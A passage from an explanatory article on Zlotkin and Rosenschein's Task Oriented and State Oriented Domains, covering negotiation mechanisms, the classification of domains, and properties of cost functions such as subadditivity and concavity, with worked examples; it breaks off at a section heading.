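# Task Oriented and State Oriented Domains: modelling negotiation among automated agents and costing their deals

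## The negotiation problem and the assumptions behind the model

Task Oriented Domains and State Oriented Domains are two classes of mathematical model for negotiation between computer programs. Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein, computer scientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed them in a series of papers between 1989 and 1996. The programs, or agents, have different owners and goals, and each may save effort by making a deal with another. In a Task Oriented Domain (TOD), an agent's goal is to complete a set of jobs that it could always finish alone, such as delivering letters. In a State Oriented Domain (SOD), the goal is to bring the world into one of a set of acceptable states, and one agent's actions can help or hinder another. Either model lets a designer describe a single meeting of agents (an encounter), list the possible deals, and calculate what each agent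 would save under each one. Most of the results concern two agents.

The work began with *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989), which models two agents as postmen who each have a bag of letters and can swap letters before they leave the post office. Only walking distance counts, so a good swap shortens the rounds. A year later, *Negotiation and Conflict Resolution in Non-Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1990) extended the model to encounters where there may be no deal that both agents would accept. These results were still about particular examples, and it was unclear which of them would hold for, say, two agents querying a shared database. *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1993) defined general categories of domain, so that a designer could classify a new case and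 look up which negotiation rules suit it.

*Rules of Encounter* (Rosenschein and Zlotkin, 1994) is the book-length account. Zlotkin and Rosenschein followed it with two long journal papers in October 1996. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* sets out the theory of TODs, and *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* does the same for SODs. In *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University*, Rosenschein himself credits this line of work with bringing mechanism design into artificial intelligence. Mechanism design is the part of game theory that studies which rules would lead self-interested players to a result the rule-maker wants.

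### Agents with different owners

The TOD paper takes a typical case from the telephone industry of its day. AT&T and MCI, two American long-distance carriers, each run computers that route message traffic. When one network is crowded and the other has room, both companies might gain if their computers shift some of the load. But each company's computers work only for that company. They share no overall score that they are trying to raise, and neither side will take on extra traffic merely because the combined network would run better.

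Zlotkin and Rosenschein contrast this with distributed problem solving, in which one designer builds all the machines for a common purpose and can program each to do whatever is best for the system. Nobody has that power when the machines have separate designers, so the rules of interaction must be chosen to give a selfish agent reason to behave well.

In the imagined setting, representatives of the companies meet to agree on a standard. One set of rules might guarantee the largest total benefit but leave one agent badly off, while another might keep the agents' benefits close together at a small loss to everyone. The theory is meant to help the representatives identify the properties of each option. The rules should be efficient, so that agreements waste no available benefit, and stable, so that no company gains by programming its agent differently afterwards. They should also be simple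 to compute, work without a central decision maker, and not favour an agent for an irrelevant reason such as who manufactured it. These aims can conflict, as efficiency and stability sometimes do.

Game theory suits negotiation among automated agents better than human bargaining in at least one respect. It assumes that a player fixes a complete plan before play begins and then follows it, which few people do but a program does by construction. It also tends to assume unlimited reasoning power, which programs lack. The SOD paper analyses only which deals exist and what properties they have, not how to compute good ones.

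### Domain, protocol and strategy

Designers must settle three things in a fixed order. They first define the domain, which specifies what counts as a goal, what operations an agent can perform, and what those operations cost. They then set the protocol, which determines what deals agents may propose and how they reach one. Finally, they settle the strategy, which is how an agent chooses its offers within the protocol. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare the protocol to the rules for moving chess pieces and the strategy to a player's way of choosing the next move.

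A school run, one of the examples in the TOD paper, illustrates the difference between domain, protocol and strategy. One parent has three children to drive to school each morning and a neighbour has four. The domain consists of the seven deliveries and the cost of driving. The protocol determines whether the parents may toss a coin for the whole trip or must divide the children between them, and whether they take turns making offers. Strategy is how each parent negotiates within those rules. One might present a schedule as a final offer, while the other opens with the schedule she likes best and concedes slowly.

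Nobody can force a company to install a strategy, so the authors look for one that is in equilibrium with itself, meaning that if every other agent uses it, an agent can do no better by using something else. A company that expects others to adopt such a strategy has no reason to depart from it.

The domain comes first because the same protocol can behave well in one domain and badly in another. For example, a protocol that lets agents propose any arrangement achieving both their goals always has at least one acceptable outcome in a TOD, since each agent can do its own jobs. In an SOD, one agent may want a block on the left of a table while the other wants the same block on the right, so no arrangement achieves both goals. Smaller differences between domains matter too. If postmen no longer have to return to the post office at the end of the day, combining two delivery rounds can cost more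 than doing them separately, which cannot happen when they must return. Even within TODs, a protocol may give agents no reason to lie about their tasks in one domain, but agents may gain by lying under the same protocol in another domain where costs combine differently.

### The six assumptions

The SOD paper states six assumptions. Each makes the calculations easier by excluding some part of ordinary bargaining.

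1. Expected-utility maximisation. Designers build their agents to seek the highest average gain, weighting each outcome by its probability. An agent prefers a 51% chance of $100 to a certain $50, because $51 is more than $50. This rules out caution about risk.
2. Isolated negotiation. An agent cannot make promises about future negotiations, and its past conduct does not affect how others treat it. This rules out reputation, returned favours and threats about next time.
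3. Comparable utilities. Designers can convert the gains of different agents into common units. This rules out encounters where one agent counts minutes, the other counts dollars, and there is no agreed rate between them.
4. Symmetric abilities. Every agent can perform every operation, at the same cost. This rules out specialists, and it lets two agents swap parts in a plan without changing what either part costs.
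5. Binding commitments. Agents keep their public promises, under monitoring and, if necessary, enforcement. This rules out backing out of a deal, even for an agent that has just lost a coin toss and would now rather not pay.
6. No explicit transfer of utility. Agents have no money or other token with which to compensate each other. This rules out side payments.

The 1989 paper began with four assumptions. Three are close to the first, second and fifth above, and the other was that each agent knows all the relevant information. For agents who might lie about their letters, the paper dropped complete knowledge and added the assumption that a lie can be discovered only during the negotiation. The 1996 list omits complete knowledge because the later papers also study agents whose goals, or the importance they attach to them, are private.

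The ban on money has the most visible effect on which deals agents accept. Suppose a deal would save one agent 10 units of work and give the other 1 extra unit. A payment worth 2 units would leave both better off, but without payments the second agent refuses. Zlotkin and Rosenschein defend the restriction on the ground that some environments may have no suitable currency, and they note that benefit can still move between agents indirectly, through the division of work or the odds of a lottery. The defence is weaker for their own telephone example, since two carriers can bill each other. The assumption that each negotiation is isolated also fits that example poorly, because the same two networks would meet repeatedly and a carrier that behaved badly in one negotiation might face consequences in the next.

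### Which deals the agents would consider

The model compares deals by their utility to each agent, which is the agent's cost of achieving its goal alone minus its expected cost under the deal. A deal is individually rational if it gives no agent a negative utility. It is Pareto optimal if no other available deal is better for one agent and at least as good for the other. The negotiation set contains the deals that are both individually rational and Pareto optimal.

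The SOD paper has a small example that can be completed to show all three. Either of two plans would satisfy both agents. Plan 1 has parts costing 6 and 3, and Plan 2 has two parts costing 5 each. The paper doesn't say what it would cost either agent to work alone, so suppose it is 7.

| Deal | Cost to A, B | Utility to A, B | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1, A takes the larger part | 6, 3 | 1, 4 | 5 | 4 |
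| Plan 1, B takes the larger part | 3, 6 | 4, 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Plan 2 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Plan 1, fair coin decides who takes which part | 4.5, 4.5 (expected) | 2.5, 2.5 | 5 | 6.25 |

All four deals are individually rational. If the protocol forbids coin tosses, the negotiation set contains only the first three, each of which is Pareto optimal because moving from any one to another leaves one agent worse off. If the protocol allows the coin toss, Plan 2 is no longer in the set, because a fair coin gives both agents an expected utility of 2.5, while Plan 2 gives them 2. If the cost of working alone were 5 instead of 7, the agent with the larger part of Plan 1 would have a utility of −1, so neither fixed version of that plan would be individually rational. The coin toss still would be, with an expected utility of 0.5 for each agent.

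The two 1996 papers contradict each other on how Pareto optimality relates to the sum of utilities. In the SOD paper, Zlotkin and Rosenschein write that a deal with the largest sum must be Pareto optimal, though a Pareto optimal deal need not have the largest sum. In the TOD paper, they write that neither property implies the other. The SOD version is correct. If another deal were better for one agent and no worse for the other, its sum would be larger, so a deal with the largest sum must be Pareto optimal. The converse is false. When coins are forbidden, Plan 2 is Pareto optimal with a sum of 4, but Plan 1 has a sum of 5.

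### Choosing one deal by the product of utilities

A negotiation set often contains many deals, and the agents must agree on one. The authors favour product-maximising mechanisms, which combine a protocol that treats the agents alike with a strategy that is in equilibrium with itself. Agents who follow that strategy agree on the deal with the largest product of utilities. This favours balanced deals. If two agents divide 5 units of saving, an even split gives the largest product, and a split that leaves one agent with nothing gives a product of zero. The agents need not calculate the product themselves, because the designers choose rules that lead to that deal.

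The 1989 paper describes one way to reach the product-maximising deal, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein later named the monotonic concession protocol. In each round both agents propose a deal simultaneously, and neither may ask for more than it asked for before. If neither concedes in some round, the talks fail and each agent does its own work. To decide who should concede, they borrow a rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen. Each agent divides what it would lose by accepting the other's offer by what it would lose if the talks failed. For an agent that asks for a utility of 4 and is offered 1, the result is (4 − 1)/4, or 0.75. The agent with the lower figure concedes because it has relatively more to lose from failure, and if the figures are equal both concede. The game theorist John Harsanyi had shown that two agents who follow this rule reach that deal.

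Zeuthen's rule is not in equilibrium when the agents can propose only fixed deals. If the figures are equal and the next round will be the last, an agent that expects the other to concede does better by holding out. The paper's fix is to have both agents choose at random in that round whether to concede. This strategy is in equilibrium, but the agents may both hold out and lose the deal, in which case the mechanism does not produce the result it is named for. When agents may propose lotteries, Zeuthen's rule is in equilibrium without the fix.

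The preference for the product comes from John Nash, who in 1950 listed five conditions that a fair bargain should meet. No party should do worse than it would without an agreement. The bargain should be Pareto optimal. If the situation is symmetric, the parties should gain equally. Changing the units or zero point of one party's utility should not change the bargain. Removing other options should not change it either. Nash proved that only the product-maximising bargain meets all five conditions. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume the first four, explicitly or implicitly. They do not assume the fifth, though it holds in some of their cases.

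Nash's proof applies to a set of possible bargains that is continuous and convex, so that every bargain between any two in the set is also available. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume neither property. A letter cannot be cut in half, so fixed divisions of work are separate points. Lotteries fill some of the gaps, but in the basic model a lottery only decides who takes which part of a single plan. It cannot mix different plans, so the set can still be non-convex.

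Several deals can therefore tie for the largest product, as the three fixed deals in the table do with a score of 4 each. Both 1996 papers break such ties by taking the deal with the larger sum, and then by chance if a tie remains. That rule discards Plan 2 and picks one of the two versions of Plan 1. The TOD paper's formal definition leaves out the comparison of sums and picks among all the tied deals with equal probability. This version is less efficient because Plan 2, which has a lower total saving, would win a third of the time.

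It also depends on the assumption that utilities are comparable. Multiplying B's utilities by 100, as if B had switched from dollars to cents, leaves the three products tied, now at 400, but changes the sums to 401, 104 and 202. The rule now always picks the first deal, in which A takes the larger part of the work, even though the work itself hasn't changed.

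## Deciding whether an encounter is task oriented or state oriented

Zlotkin and Rosenschein separate the two kinds of domain by side effects, which are changes one agent's plan makes to the world that help or hinder another agent's goal. Of the two, only SODs allow them. A designer can ask three questions to classify a new case.

1. Can each agent always finish alone, at a known cost?
2. Can one agent's actions block another's goal, or make it more expensive?
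3. Can one agent's actions achieve another's goal by accident, or make it cheaper?

An encounter is task oriented if and only if the three answers are yes, no and no, in that order. The first answer is no if a job, such as carrying a heavy table, needs two agents. It is also no if a telephone carrier's network is so full that it has to drop calls. The load-sharing example from the telephone industry is therefore task oriented only if each carrier has room for all its own traffic.

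The questions apply to every possible encounter in the domain, because designers choose the protocol before they know what goals their agents will have. The domain is an SOD if some possible encounters have side effects, even when most have none.

### The school run, the shared car and the garage

The neighbours' school run passes the test. Each parent has a car and can deliver her own children whatever the other parent does. If both families have a child at the same school, one parent could take both children in one trip, so a deal could save a trip. This cannot happen by accident, because the parents must arrange for the neighbour's child to be in the car. Similarly, one postman can deliver another's letter only if the other hands it over. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that if the parents fail to agree, neither is worse off than if she had no neighbour.

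A couple with one car fails the second question. Driving is the best way for each of them to get to work, but they work in different places and cannot both take the car. The wife could take a taxi, or her husband could drop her off and then drive on to his own job. If his drive takes 20 minutes alone and 35 with the detour, his wife's presence adds 15 minutes to his trip, which is impossible in a TOD.

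This case also shows that "alone" in the first question can mean either that no other agent exists or that the other agent exists but there is no deal. The two meanings give the same cost for the school run but not for the couple. If the husband were the only person in the world, he would drive for 20 minutes, but if the couple fail to agree and his wife leaves first, he has to pay for a taxi. Stand-alone cost always has the first meaning, and only a TOD guarantees that it is also the agent's cost if negotiation fails.

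The same couple's weekend plans fail the third question. The husband wants to do carpentry in the garage, where the car is parked, and his wife wants to drive to a baseball game. On his own, he would have to move the car first. By driving to the game, she unintentionally clears the garage and saves him that work without any deal. A TOD model cannot represent this saving, because its agents can gain from one another only by agreeing to redistribute tasks.

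The garage example also shows that an encounter can be state oriented without being uncooperative. In their 1989 paper, Zlotkin and Rosenschein contrasted cooperative domains with non-cooperative ones, where each agent would do better alone. The husband who wants the garage does better because his wife is there. An SOD covers his case, which fits neither the later definition of a TOD nor the earlier description of a non-cooperative domain.

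### Limited storage space

Container delivery is task oriented in one version and state oriented in another. In the task oriented version, agents carry containers from a central distribution point to warehouses that can hold any number of them. The cost is the length of the route. No delivery can interfere with another, and an agent delivers another agent's container only if the two agents exchanged it before setting out.

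In the SOD version, Zlotkin and Rosenschein limit the space in each warehouse. This causes interference, because an agent cannot unload at a full warehouse. Containers also start at warehouses instead of a central point, a truck holds at most five, and loading or unloading a container costs 1 on top of the driving distance. The truck limit does not itself cause interference, because agents can rent as many trucks as they like at every warehouse.

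Suppose a warehouse has one space left, and two agents each want to bring a container there from a depot 4 units away. For either agent alone, loading costs 1, driving 4 and unloading 1, for a total of 6. If both go, the second to arrive finds the warehouse full. It can make room by loading another container onto its truck, which raises its cost to 7. But if the agents need every container in the warehouse to stay there, no plan can achieve both goals.

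The same limit can also lead one agent to help another by accident. If the warehouse is full at the start, delivering there costs a lone agent 7, including 1 to make room. If another agent first removes a container to meet its own goal, the delivery costs only 6. A resource limit matters only if the agents can reach it, so both effects would disappear if each warehouse had room for every container that could arrive.

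### Pegs in black and white holes

The black and white hole domain is an example in the TOD paper, but it looks like an SOD. It has identical pegs, a basket, and holes that hold one peg each. One agent has a list of black holes to fill or empty, and the other has a list of white ones. An agent can pick up a peg or put one down, each at a cost of 1, and can hold only one peg at a time. This is much like a blocks world, the standard example of an SOD, in which agents rearrange blocks and can easily disturb each other's work.

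Zlotkin and Rosenschein classify the pegs-and-holes domain as task oriented because there are enough pegs for both agents' goals and each agent has at least one lowest-cost plan that leaves the other's holes alone. The starting arrangement of pegs affects the costs, but a task oriented domain's cost function may depend on the initial state of the world, as long as it does not depend on the other agents' tasks.

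An agent gains nothing by using the other agent's holes. Suppose it has F empty holes to fill and E full holes to empty. It must put down at least F pegs and pick up at least E. If it finishes with nothing in its hand, as the paper's examples assume, it picks up exactly as many pegs as it puts down, so its cost is at least twice the larger of F and E. It can achieve that cost by moving pegs from the holes it wants empty to the holes it wants full, taking any missing pegs from the basket or putting any surplus there.

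This works only if the basket starts with enough pegs to cover what both agents need beyond those they can move between their own holes, which is a stronger condition than the one the paper states. Suppose the only peg is in a black hole and the basket is empty. One agent wants the black hole empty and the other wants a white hole full. One peg is enough for both goals, but the second agent has to take it from the black hole and so achieves the first agent's goal by accident, which means the domain is not a TOD.

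Side effects are still possible even with a full basket. Taking a peg from the basket costs the same as taking one from the other agent's hole, so an agent that cares only about its own cost has no reason to prefer the basket. A designer who wants to treat the domain as a TOD should add a rule that agents leave each other's holes alone unless they have a deal. The rule doesn't raise the agents' costs, and they can still cooperate. If one has a white hole to empty and the other a black hole to fill, each would have a cost of 2 alone, but under a deal one of them can move the peg directly from the first hole to the second for a total cost of 2.

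### Writing a TOD as an SOD

Both 1996 papers state that every TOD can be written as an SOD, but neither shows how. The following reconstruction shows how to do this for two agents, A and B.

- A world state consists of two lists, one of A's outstanding tasks and one of B's.
- In the initial state, each list contains all of that agent's tasks. A's goal is the set of all states in which A's list is empty, whatever is on B's list. B's goal is defined in the same way.
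- A solo plan removes tasks only from the list of the agent that carries it out. That agent pays what the TOD's cost function gives for those tasks, and the other pays nothing.
- A joint plan divides all the outstanding tasks between the agents and empties both lists. Each agent pays the cost of the tasks it takes on.

Suppose parent A has children at Hill School and North School, parent B has children at Hill School and South School, and each school is a separate round trip of 10 minutes. If A carries out her solo plan, she drives for 20 minutes and empties her list, but B's list still contains Hill and South because B's child was not in the car when A drove to Hill. Each agent therefore needs its own list. With a single shared list, A's trip would cross off Hill for both families, a side effect that the original TOD does not have. Under a joint plan, A could make the Hill trip for both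 families and then the North trip, taking 20 minutes, while B makes the South trip in 10, and both lists would be empty.

The reconstruction keeps the properties of the original domain. Each agent's stand-alone cost is still the cost of its own task set. An agent's solo plan never changes the other agent's task list, so it neither interferes with the other agent nor accidentally helps it. A joint plan in which each agent does its own tasks always achieves both goals at no extra cost to either.

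The cost of a plan must be the cost of its whole set of tasks, not the sum of the costs of its steps. In the delivery domain with unlimited storage, two warehouses can each be 1 unit from the distribution point, in opposite directions. Delivering to either one costs 1, but delivering to both costs 3, because the driver has to come back past the distribution point. If an agent in the SOD could chain two solo plans and add up their costs, the total would be 2, which leaves out the trip back to the distribution point.

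Every TOD is an SOD, but some SODs are not TODs. The couple with one car are in such an SOD, because one agent's plan can raise the other's cost.

A designer could use the more general SOD model for everything, but it can make an encounter harder to describe and analyse. Under this construction, the school run with three children in one family and four in the other has 128 states, one for each combination of deliveries still to be made. The TOD version needs only two lists and a cost function. The SOD version also makes it harder to see that an acceptable deal always exists. It therefore makes sense to choose the narrowest class that fits the encounter.

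### Goals that agents can partly achieve

In an SOD an agent either achieves its goal or does not, so delivering four containers out of five counts as failure. If four is better than none, the designer needs a Worth Oriented Domain (WOD), in which each agent assigns a value to every possible final state. An SOD is the special case where every state outside the goal has a value of zero. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of TileWorld, a simulated grid on which agents push tiles into holes. An agent prefers to fill all its holes, but filling some still has value. In *Compromise in negotiation* (1996), agents bargain over how far each goal will be achieved as well as over the joint plan, which often gives them a better deal. An SOD agent can also have a "worth", but that is a single number, the highest cost it would accept to achieve its whole goal.

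### Signs of a wrong choice

The clearest sign that a designer has mistaken an SOD for a TOD is that an agent's "stand-alone" cost changes when other agents act. The designer can check this by calculating the cost of the agent's lowest-cost plan in an otherwise empty world, then recalculating it after the other agents have carried out their own plans. A higher second figure means the other agents interfered, and a lower one means they helped by accident. As the pegs example shows, the check is worth repeating for every lowest-cost plan the other agents might choose.

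An example in the Zlotkin and Rosenschein paper on SODs shows what a designer can miss by choosing the wrong type of domain. Three agents share a communication line that two can use at once. Using the line costs nothing, but each unit of time spent waiting costs 1. The first and third agents need the line for two units of time and the second needs it for three. An agent with the line to itself would never wait, so its cost would be zero. When all three share the line, they wait for a total of at least two units, because nobody can finish before then and one of the three is always left out. In the paper's schedule the third agent does all the waiting, at a cost of 2. A designer who treated each unit of use as a task would give every set of tasks a cost of zero and conclude that the agents had nothing to negotiate about, when they actually need to decide who waits.

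In a TOD, the cost of a set of tasks also cannot depend on the other agents' tasks. If the designer keeps needing to add conditions to the cost function, such as "unless the other agent is also going there", the domain is an SOD.

Another test is what happens when negotiation fails. In a TOD, an agent only misses a saving. In an SOD, one agent may be able to leave the other worse off than if it were alone, and can threaten to do so. Weinberger and Rosenschein (2004) modelled such threats in *Passive threats among agents in state oriented domains*. An agent designed to assume that its stand-alone cost is guaranteed would not be prepared for them.

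## Specifying tasks and a cost function

After classifying a domain as task oriented, a designer lists the possible tasks and specifies what each combination of them costs. Listing the tasks is usually easy, but specifying the costs is harder. Costs combine differently for postmen, database users and people sending faxes, which affects how agents can divide a saving and whether they gain by lying about their tasks.

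### The formal definition

Zlotkin and Rosenschein define a TOD as a triple (T, A, c). T is the set of all possible tasks, A is the list of agents, and c is a cost function that gives a number for each finite set of tasks. An encounter is an ordered list of task sets (T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ), one for each agent.

In the previous section's school run, where each trip takes 10 minutes, the encounter is ({Hill, North}, {Hill, South}). The combined set, {Hill, North, South}, costs 30 minutes instead of 40 because it includes Hill only once.

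The cost function has to meet four conditions.

1. It has a value for every finite set of tasks. T may be infinite, as it is for database queries, but each agent's goal is finite and must be achievable. A postman's road network therefore has to connect every address to the post office.
2. It is monotonic. If every task in X is also in Y, then c(X) ≤ c(Y), so extra tasks never make the work cheaper.
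3. The empty set costs 0. Together with the second condition, this means that no cost is negative. If a company pays rent on its vans even on days when they stay in the garage, the designer should leave the rent out, since no deal could change it.
4. It is the same for every agent. The only input to c is the set of tasks, so it makes no difference who does them. This is the assumption of symmetric abilities.

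The pegs-and-holes domain does not quite meet the first condition. "Fill hole 1" and "empty hole 1" are both possible tasks, but no plan can achieve both, so a set containing both has no cost. Zlotkin and Rosenschein define costs in this domain only for consistent sets. This restriction causes no problem because each agent's own list is consistent and the two agents' lists involve different holes.

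Since c takes sets of tasks, the designer must also decide when two jobs count as the same task. For postmen, each task is an address, so ten letters to one address are a single task, and one visit can serve both agents. This is reasonable when carrying and posting a letter costs nothing. But if unloading each container costs 1, as in the limited-storage example, each container needs to be a separate task. Otherwise, if two agents each had a container for the same warehouse, the two deliveries would merge into one task and c would count only one unloading.

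### Four cost functions

| Domain | A task is | c(X) is |
|---|---|---|
| Postmen | an address on a road network | the length of the shortest round trip from the post office that visits every address in X |
| Delivery | a warehouse on a road network | the length of the shortest route from the distribution point that visits every warehouse in X and ends anywhere |
| Database queries | a query | the smallest number of database operations that produces the answers to every query in X |
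| Fax | a receiving location | the sum of the costs of connecting to each location in X |

Postmen and delivery agents can carry any number of items. Fax senders can swap messages for free, and once a sender has connected to a location, it can send any number of faxes there at no extra cost.

Database agents can exchange results, and the result of one query can be the starting point for another. Suppose one agent wants the records of all female employees earning over $50,000 and another wants the records of all female employees with more than three children. Both need to extract the female employees first. If one agent extracts them and passes on the result, the other saves an operation.

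### Subadditive, concave and modular costs

Zlotkin and Rosenschein classify TODs by three conditions on c. Below, X ∪ Y is the set of tasks in X, Y or both, X ∩ Y is the set of tasks in both, and X ⊆ Y means every task in X is also in Y.

A domain is subadditive if, for all finite sets X and Y,

c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y).

Doing two sets of tasks together then never costs more than doing them separately.

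A domain is concave if, whenever X ⊆ Y, and for any set Z,

c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X).

The left side is what Z adds to the cost of the larger set, and the right side is what it adds to the cost of the smaller one. In a concave domain, taking on the same extra work never adds more to an agent's cost when the agent already has more to do.

A domain is modular if

c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y).

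Here only the overlap between two sets produces a saving.

Researchers today usually call the concave condition "submodular" and often write it as c(X ∪ Y) + c(X ∩ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y). Anily and Haviv use this formula to define a concave game in *Subadditive and Homogeneous of Degree One Games Are Totally Balanced*. Platz (2017), in *On the submodularity of multi-depot traveling salesman games*, instead compares the cost of adding a single item to a smaller and a larger set. For a monotonic cost function, all three versions are equivalent. Research on assigning tasks to machines whose owners may lie about their costs also uses these terms, for example in *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture for submodular valuations* (2019).

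Every modular TOD is concave. To prove this, take X ⊆ Y and any Z. Every task in both X and Z is also in both Y and Z, so by monotonicity

c(X ∩ Z) ≤ c(Y ∩ Z).

Modularity allows us to rewrite each side:

c(X) + c(Z) − c(X ∪ Z) ≤ c(Y) + c(Z) − c(Y ∪ Z).

Cancelling c(Z) and rearranging gives the concave condition.

Every concave TOD is also subadditive. If X is the empty set, the concavity condition becomes c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(Z) − c(∅). Since c(∅) = 0, this simplifies to c(Y ∪ Z) ≤ c(Y) + c(Z).

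Modularity is a very strict condition because the empty set of tasks has zero cost. Two different single tasks have nothing in common, so in a modular domain their joint cost must equal the sum of their separate costs. Adding tasks one at a time extends this to any set. A TOD is therefore modular only if each task has a fixed cost that doesn't depend on the agent's other tasks.

### Which domains meet which conditions

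In the table below, "no" means that at least one combination of tasks breaks the condition, even if most do not.

| Domain | Subadditive | Concave | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fax | yes | yes | yes |
| Postmen, star-shaped network with the post office at the centre | yes | yes | yes |
| Postmen, tree-shaped networks in general | yes | yes | no |
| Postmen, equal direct roads between all places | yes | yes | no |
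| Postmen, road networks in general | yes | no | no |
| Database queries, one condition per operation | yes | no | no |
| Pegs and holes | yes | no | no |
| Delivery | no | no | no |

Two of these entries differ from those in the TOD paper, which classifies the postmen domain with equal direct roads as modular and the database domain as concave.

The fax domain is modular because its cost function is a sum of fixed prices. Delivering post on a star-shaped road network with the post office at the centre is modular for the same reason. The postman has to return to the centre between any two addresses, so each address adds twice the length of its own road to the cost.

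The delivery domain is not subadditive, which is the weakest condition, because the two warehouses in the earlier example cost 1 each but 3 together. By the proofs above, it cannot be concave or modular either. An agent can always finish one set, drive back the way it came and then start on the other, so combining two sets costs at most the sum of their separate costs plus the smaller of those costs, which equals the 3 in the example.

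Postmen avoid this problem because each round ends where the next begins. A postman can always do the round for X and then the round for Y, at a cost of c(X) + c(Y), so the shortest combined round cannot be longer than that.

### Why postmen's costs are not concave

Zlotkin and Rosenschein use a network of eight places to show that the postmen domain is not concave. Seven of them, a to g, form a ring, with the post office at a. The eighth, h, has one road to a and another to d. Every road has length 1.

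| Addresses to visit | A shortest round | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| b, c | a–b–c–b–a | 4 |
| d, e, f, g | a–g–f–e–d–h–a | 6 |
| d, e, f, g, h | a–g–f–e–d–h–a | 6 |
| b, c, d, e, f, g | a–b–c–d–e–f–g–a | 7 |
| b, c, d, e, f, g, h | a–b–c–d–e–f–g–a–h–a | 9 |

A postman who has to visit d, e, f and g already passes through h on the way home, so adding h costs nothing. If the postman also has to visit b and c, the best route goes around the ring and misses h, so adding h costs 2. This breaks concavity, because adding h costs more with the larger set. The costs are still subadditive. For example, the sets {b, c} and {d, e, f, g} cost 4 and 6 separately but only 7 together.

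This can't happen on a tree, which is a network with no loops. Only one route leads to each address without doubling back, and the postman has to travel every road on it once in each direction. The cost of a set of addresses is therefore twice the total length of the roads needed to connect them to the post office. An extra address adds only the roads that the postman does not already use. If one set contains another, it already uses all the smaller set's roads, so an extra address adds no more to its cost than to the smaller set's.

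Trees are usually not modular, though, because the routes to two addresses can overlap. Suppose the post office is at the end of one road of a star instead of the centre, and two addresses are at the ends of two other roads, all of length 1. Visiting either address alone costs 4, but visiting both costs 6 rather than 8, because the postman travels between the post office and the centre only once each way.

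Some networks that are not trees also guarantee concavity. Operations researchers call the postmen cost function a Steiner travelling salesman cost, meaning that the traveller has to visit only some places on the network and can pass through a place more than once. Platz describes an exact test for networks that guarantee concavity, which follows from work by Herer and Penn in 1995. For each pair of places, the test ignores any direct road between them and considers every set of other places whose removal would cut all remaining routes between the two, provided that every place in the set is needed to do so. If no such set, for any pair, has more than two members, the costs are concave for every choice of road lengths and post office. Otherwise, some choice makes them non-concave.

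Trees and single rings pass this test. The eight-place network fails because it has three separate routes between a and d. Cutting all three requires removing h, one of b and c, and one of e, f and g. Closing the road between h and d would restore concavity. The set {d, e, f, g} would then cost 7, and h would add 2 to either that set or the larger one.

The result for trees also depends on having a single starting point. In an example from Platz's paper, five places lie in a row with roads of length 1 between neighbours. Each end place is a depot with its own van, and the three places in between are numbered 1, 2 and 3. Serving place 2 alone costs 4, and adding place 3 costs nothing extra because the van from the right-hand depot passes it on the way. But serving 1 and 2 costs 4, while serving all three costs 6, so place 3 adds 2 to the cost of {1, 2}. A carrier with several depots therefore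 can't assume concavity just because its roads form a tree.

### The fully connected network

The 1996 paper also considers a network where a direct road of length 1 joins every pair of places. The postman takes one road to each address and one more home, so a round that visits a set X of addresses costs |X| + 1, where |X| is the number of addresses. Zlotkin and Rosenschein put this formula into the modular equation, find that both sides are equal, and conclude that the domain is modular.

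The formula is wrong for the empty set. It gives a cost of 1, but a postman with no letters stays at the post office, so the cost is 0. If a and b are different addresses and neither is the post office, visiting either one alone costs 2 and visiting both costs 3. The sets {a} and {b} have no address in common, so the modular equation would require a joint cost of 2 + 2 − 0 = 4, not 3.

The equation holds when the two sets overlap. For {a, b} and {b, c}, it gives 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, which is the correct cost of visiting all three addresses. It fails whenever both sets are non-empty and share no address.

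The domain is still concave. Adding k new addresses costs k + 1 if the postman had none before and k otherwise, so the added cost never rises with the postman's existing workload. The same is true wherever an agent incurs a fixed cost on days when it works, plus a cost for each task. A designer who treated such a domain as modular would be relying on results that Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved only for domains where the total is the sum of constant task costs.

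They also write that fully connected networks with roads of unequal length are not even concave. They argue that one can add roads to the eight-place network until every pair has a direct road, and make the new roads so long that nobody would use them. That proves that some of these networks are not concave, without proving it for all of them. With a post office and three addresses, every choice of lengths gives concave costs, because cutting all indirect routes between two of the four places requires removing only the other two. With four or more addresses, cutting these routes requires removing at least three places, so some choices of length break concavity.

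### Databases and pegs

The paper gives no proof that database queries are concave, and a small example contradicts it. Suppose each operation can filter records by one condition, which is the kind of operation in the paper's own example of extracting the female employees first. The conditions are that an employee is female, earns over $50,000 and has more than ten years of seniority. Consider three queries:

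- P: employees who meet all three conditions
- Q: women earning over $50,000
- R: employees earning over $50,000 with more than ten years of seniority

P alone takes three operations, one for each condition. The agent can apply the filters in any order, so it can produce one of the other queries as an intermediate step. Filtering by sex, then pay, then seniority produces Q after two steps and P after three. Filtering by seniority, then pay, then sex produces R and then P. So {P}, {P, Q} and {P, R} all cost 3. But {P, Q, R} costs 4, because each query needs its own operation and the first operation can only produce a list filtered by one condition. R therefore adds 0 to the cost of {P} but 1 to the cost of {P, Q}. As in the postmen example, this breaks concavity because an agent with fewer tasks can choose a route that includes the extra one.

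Whether the cost function is modular depends on which operations are available. If one operation can filter by any number of conditions at once, each of these queries takes one operation, so the cost is the number of different queries. This cost function is modular, but the agents no longer save anything by sharing the list of female employees. A designer should therefore fix the list of operations before classifying a database domain, and assume only subadditivity if each operation tests only one condition.

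Zlotkin and Rosenschein recognise that the pegs-and-holes domain isn't concave. In their example, hole 1 is empty and holes 2 and 3 are full. Filling hole 1 costs 2. The agent can take the peg from hole 3, so having to empty hole 3 as well adds nothing to the cost. But if the agent has to fill hole 1 and empty hole 2, it can do both by moving one peg, again at a cost of 2. Having to empty hole 3 as well then adds 2, because the agent must move another peg to the basket.

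### Finding the lowest cost

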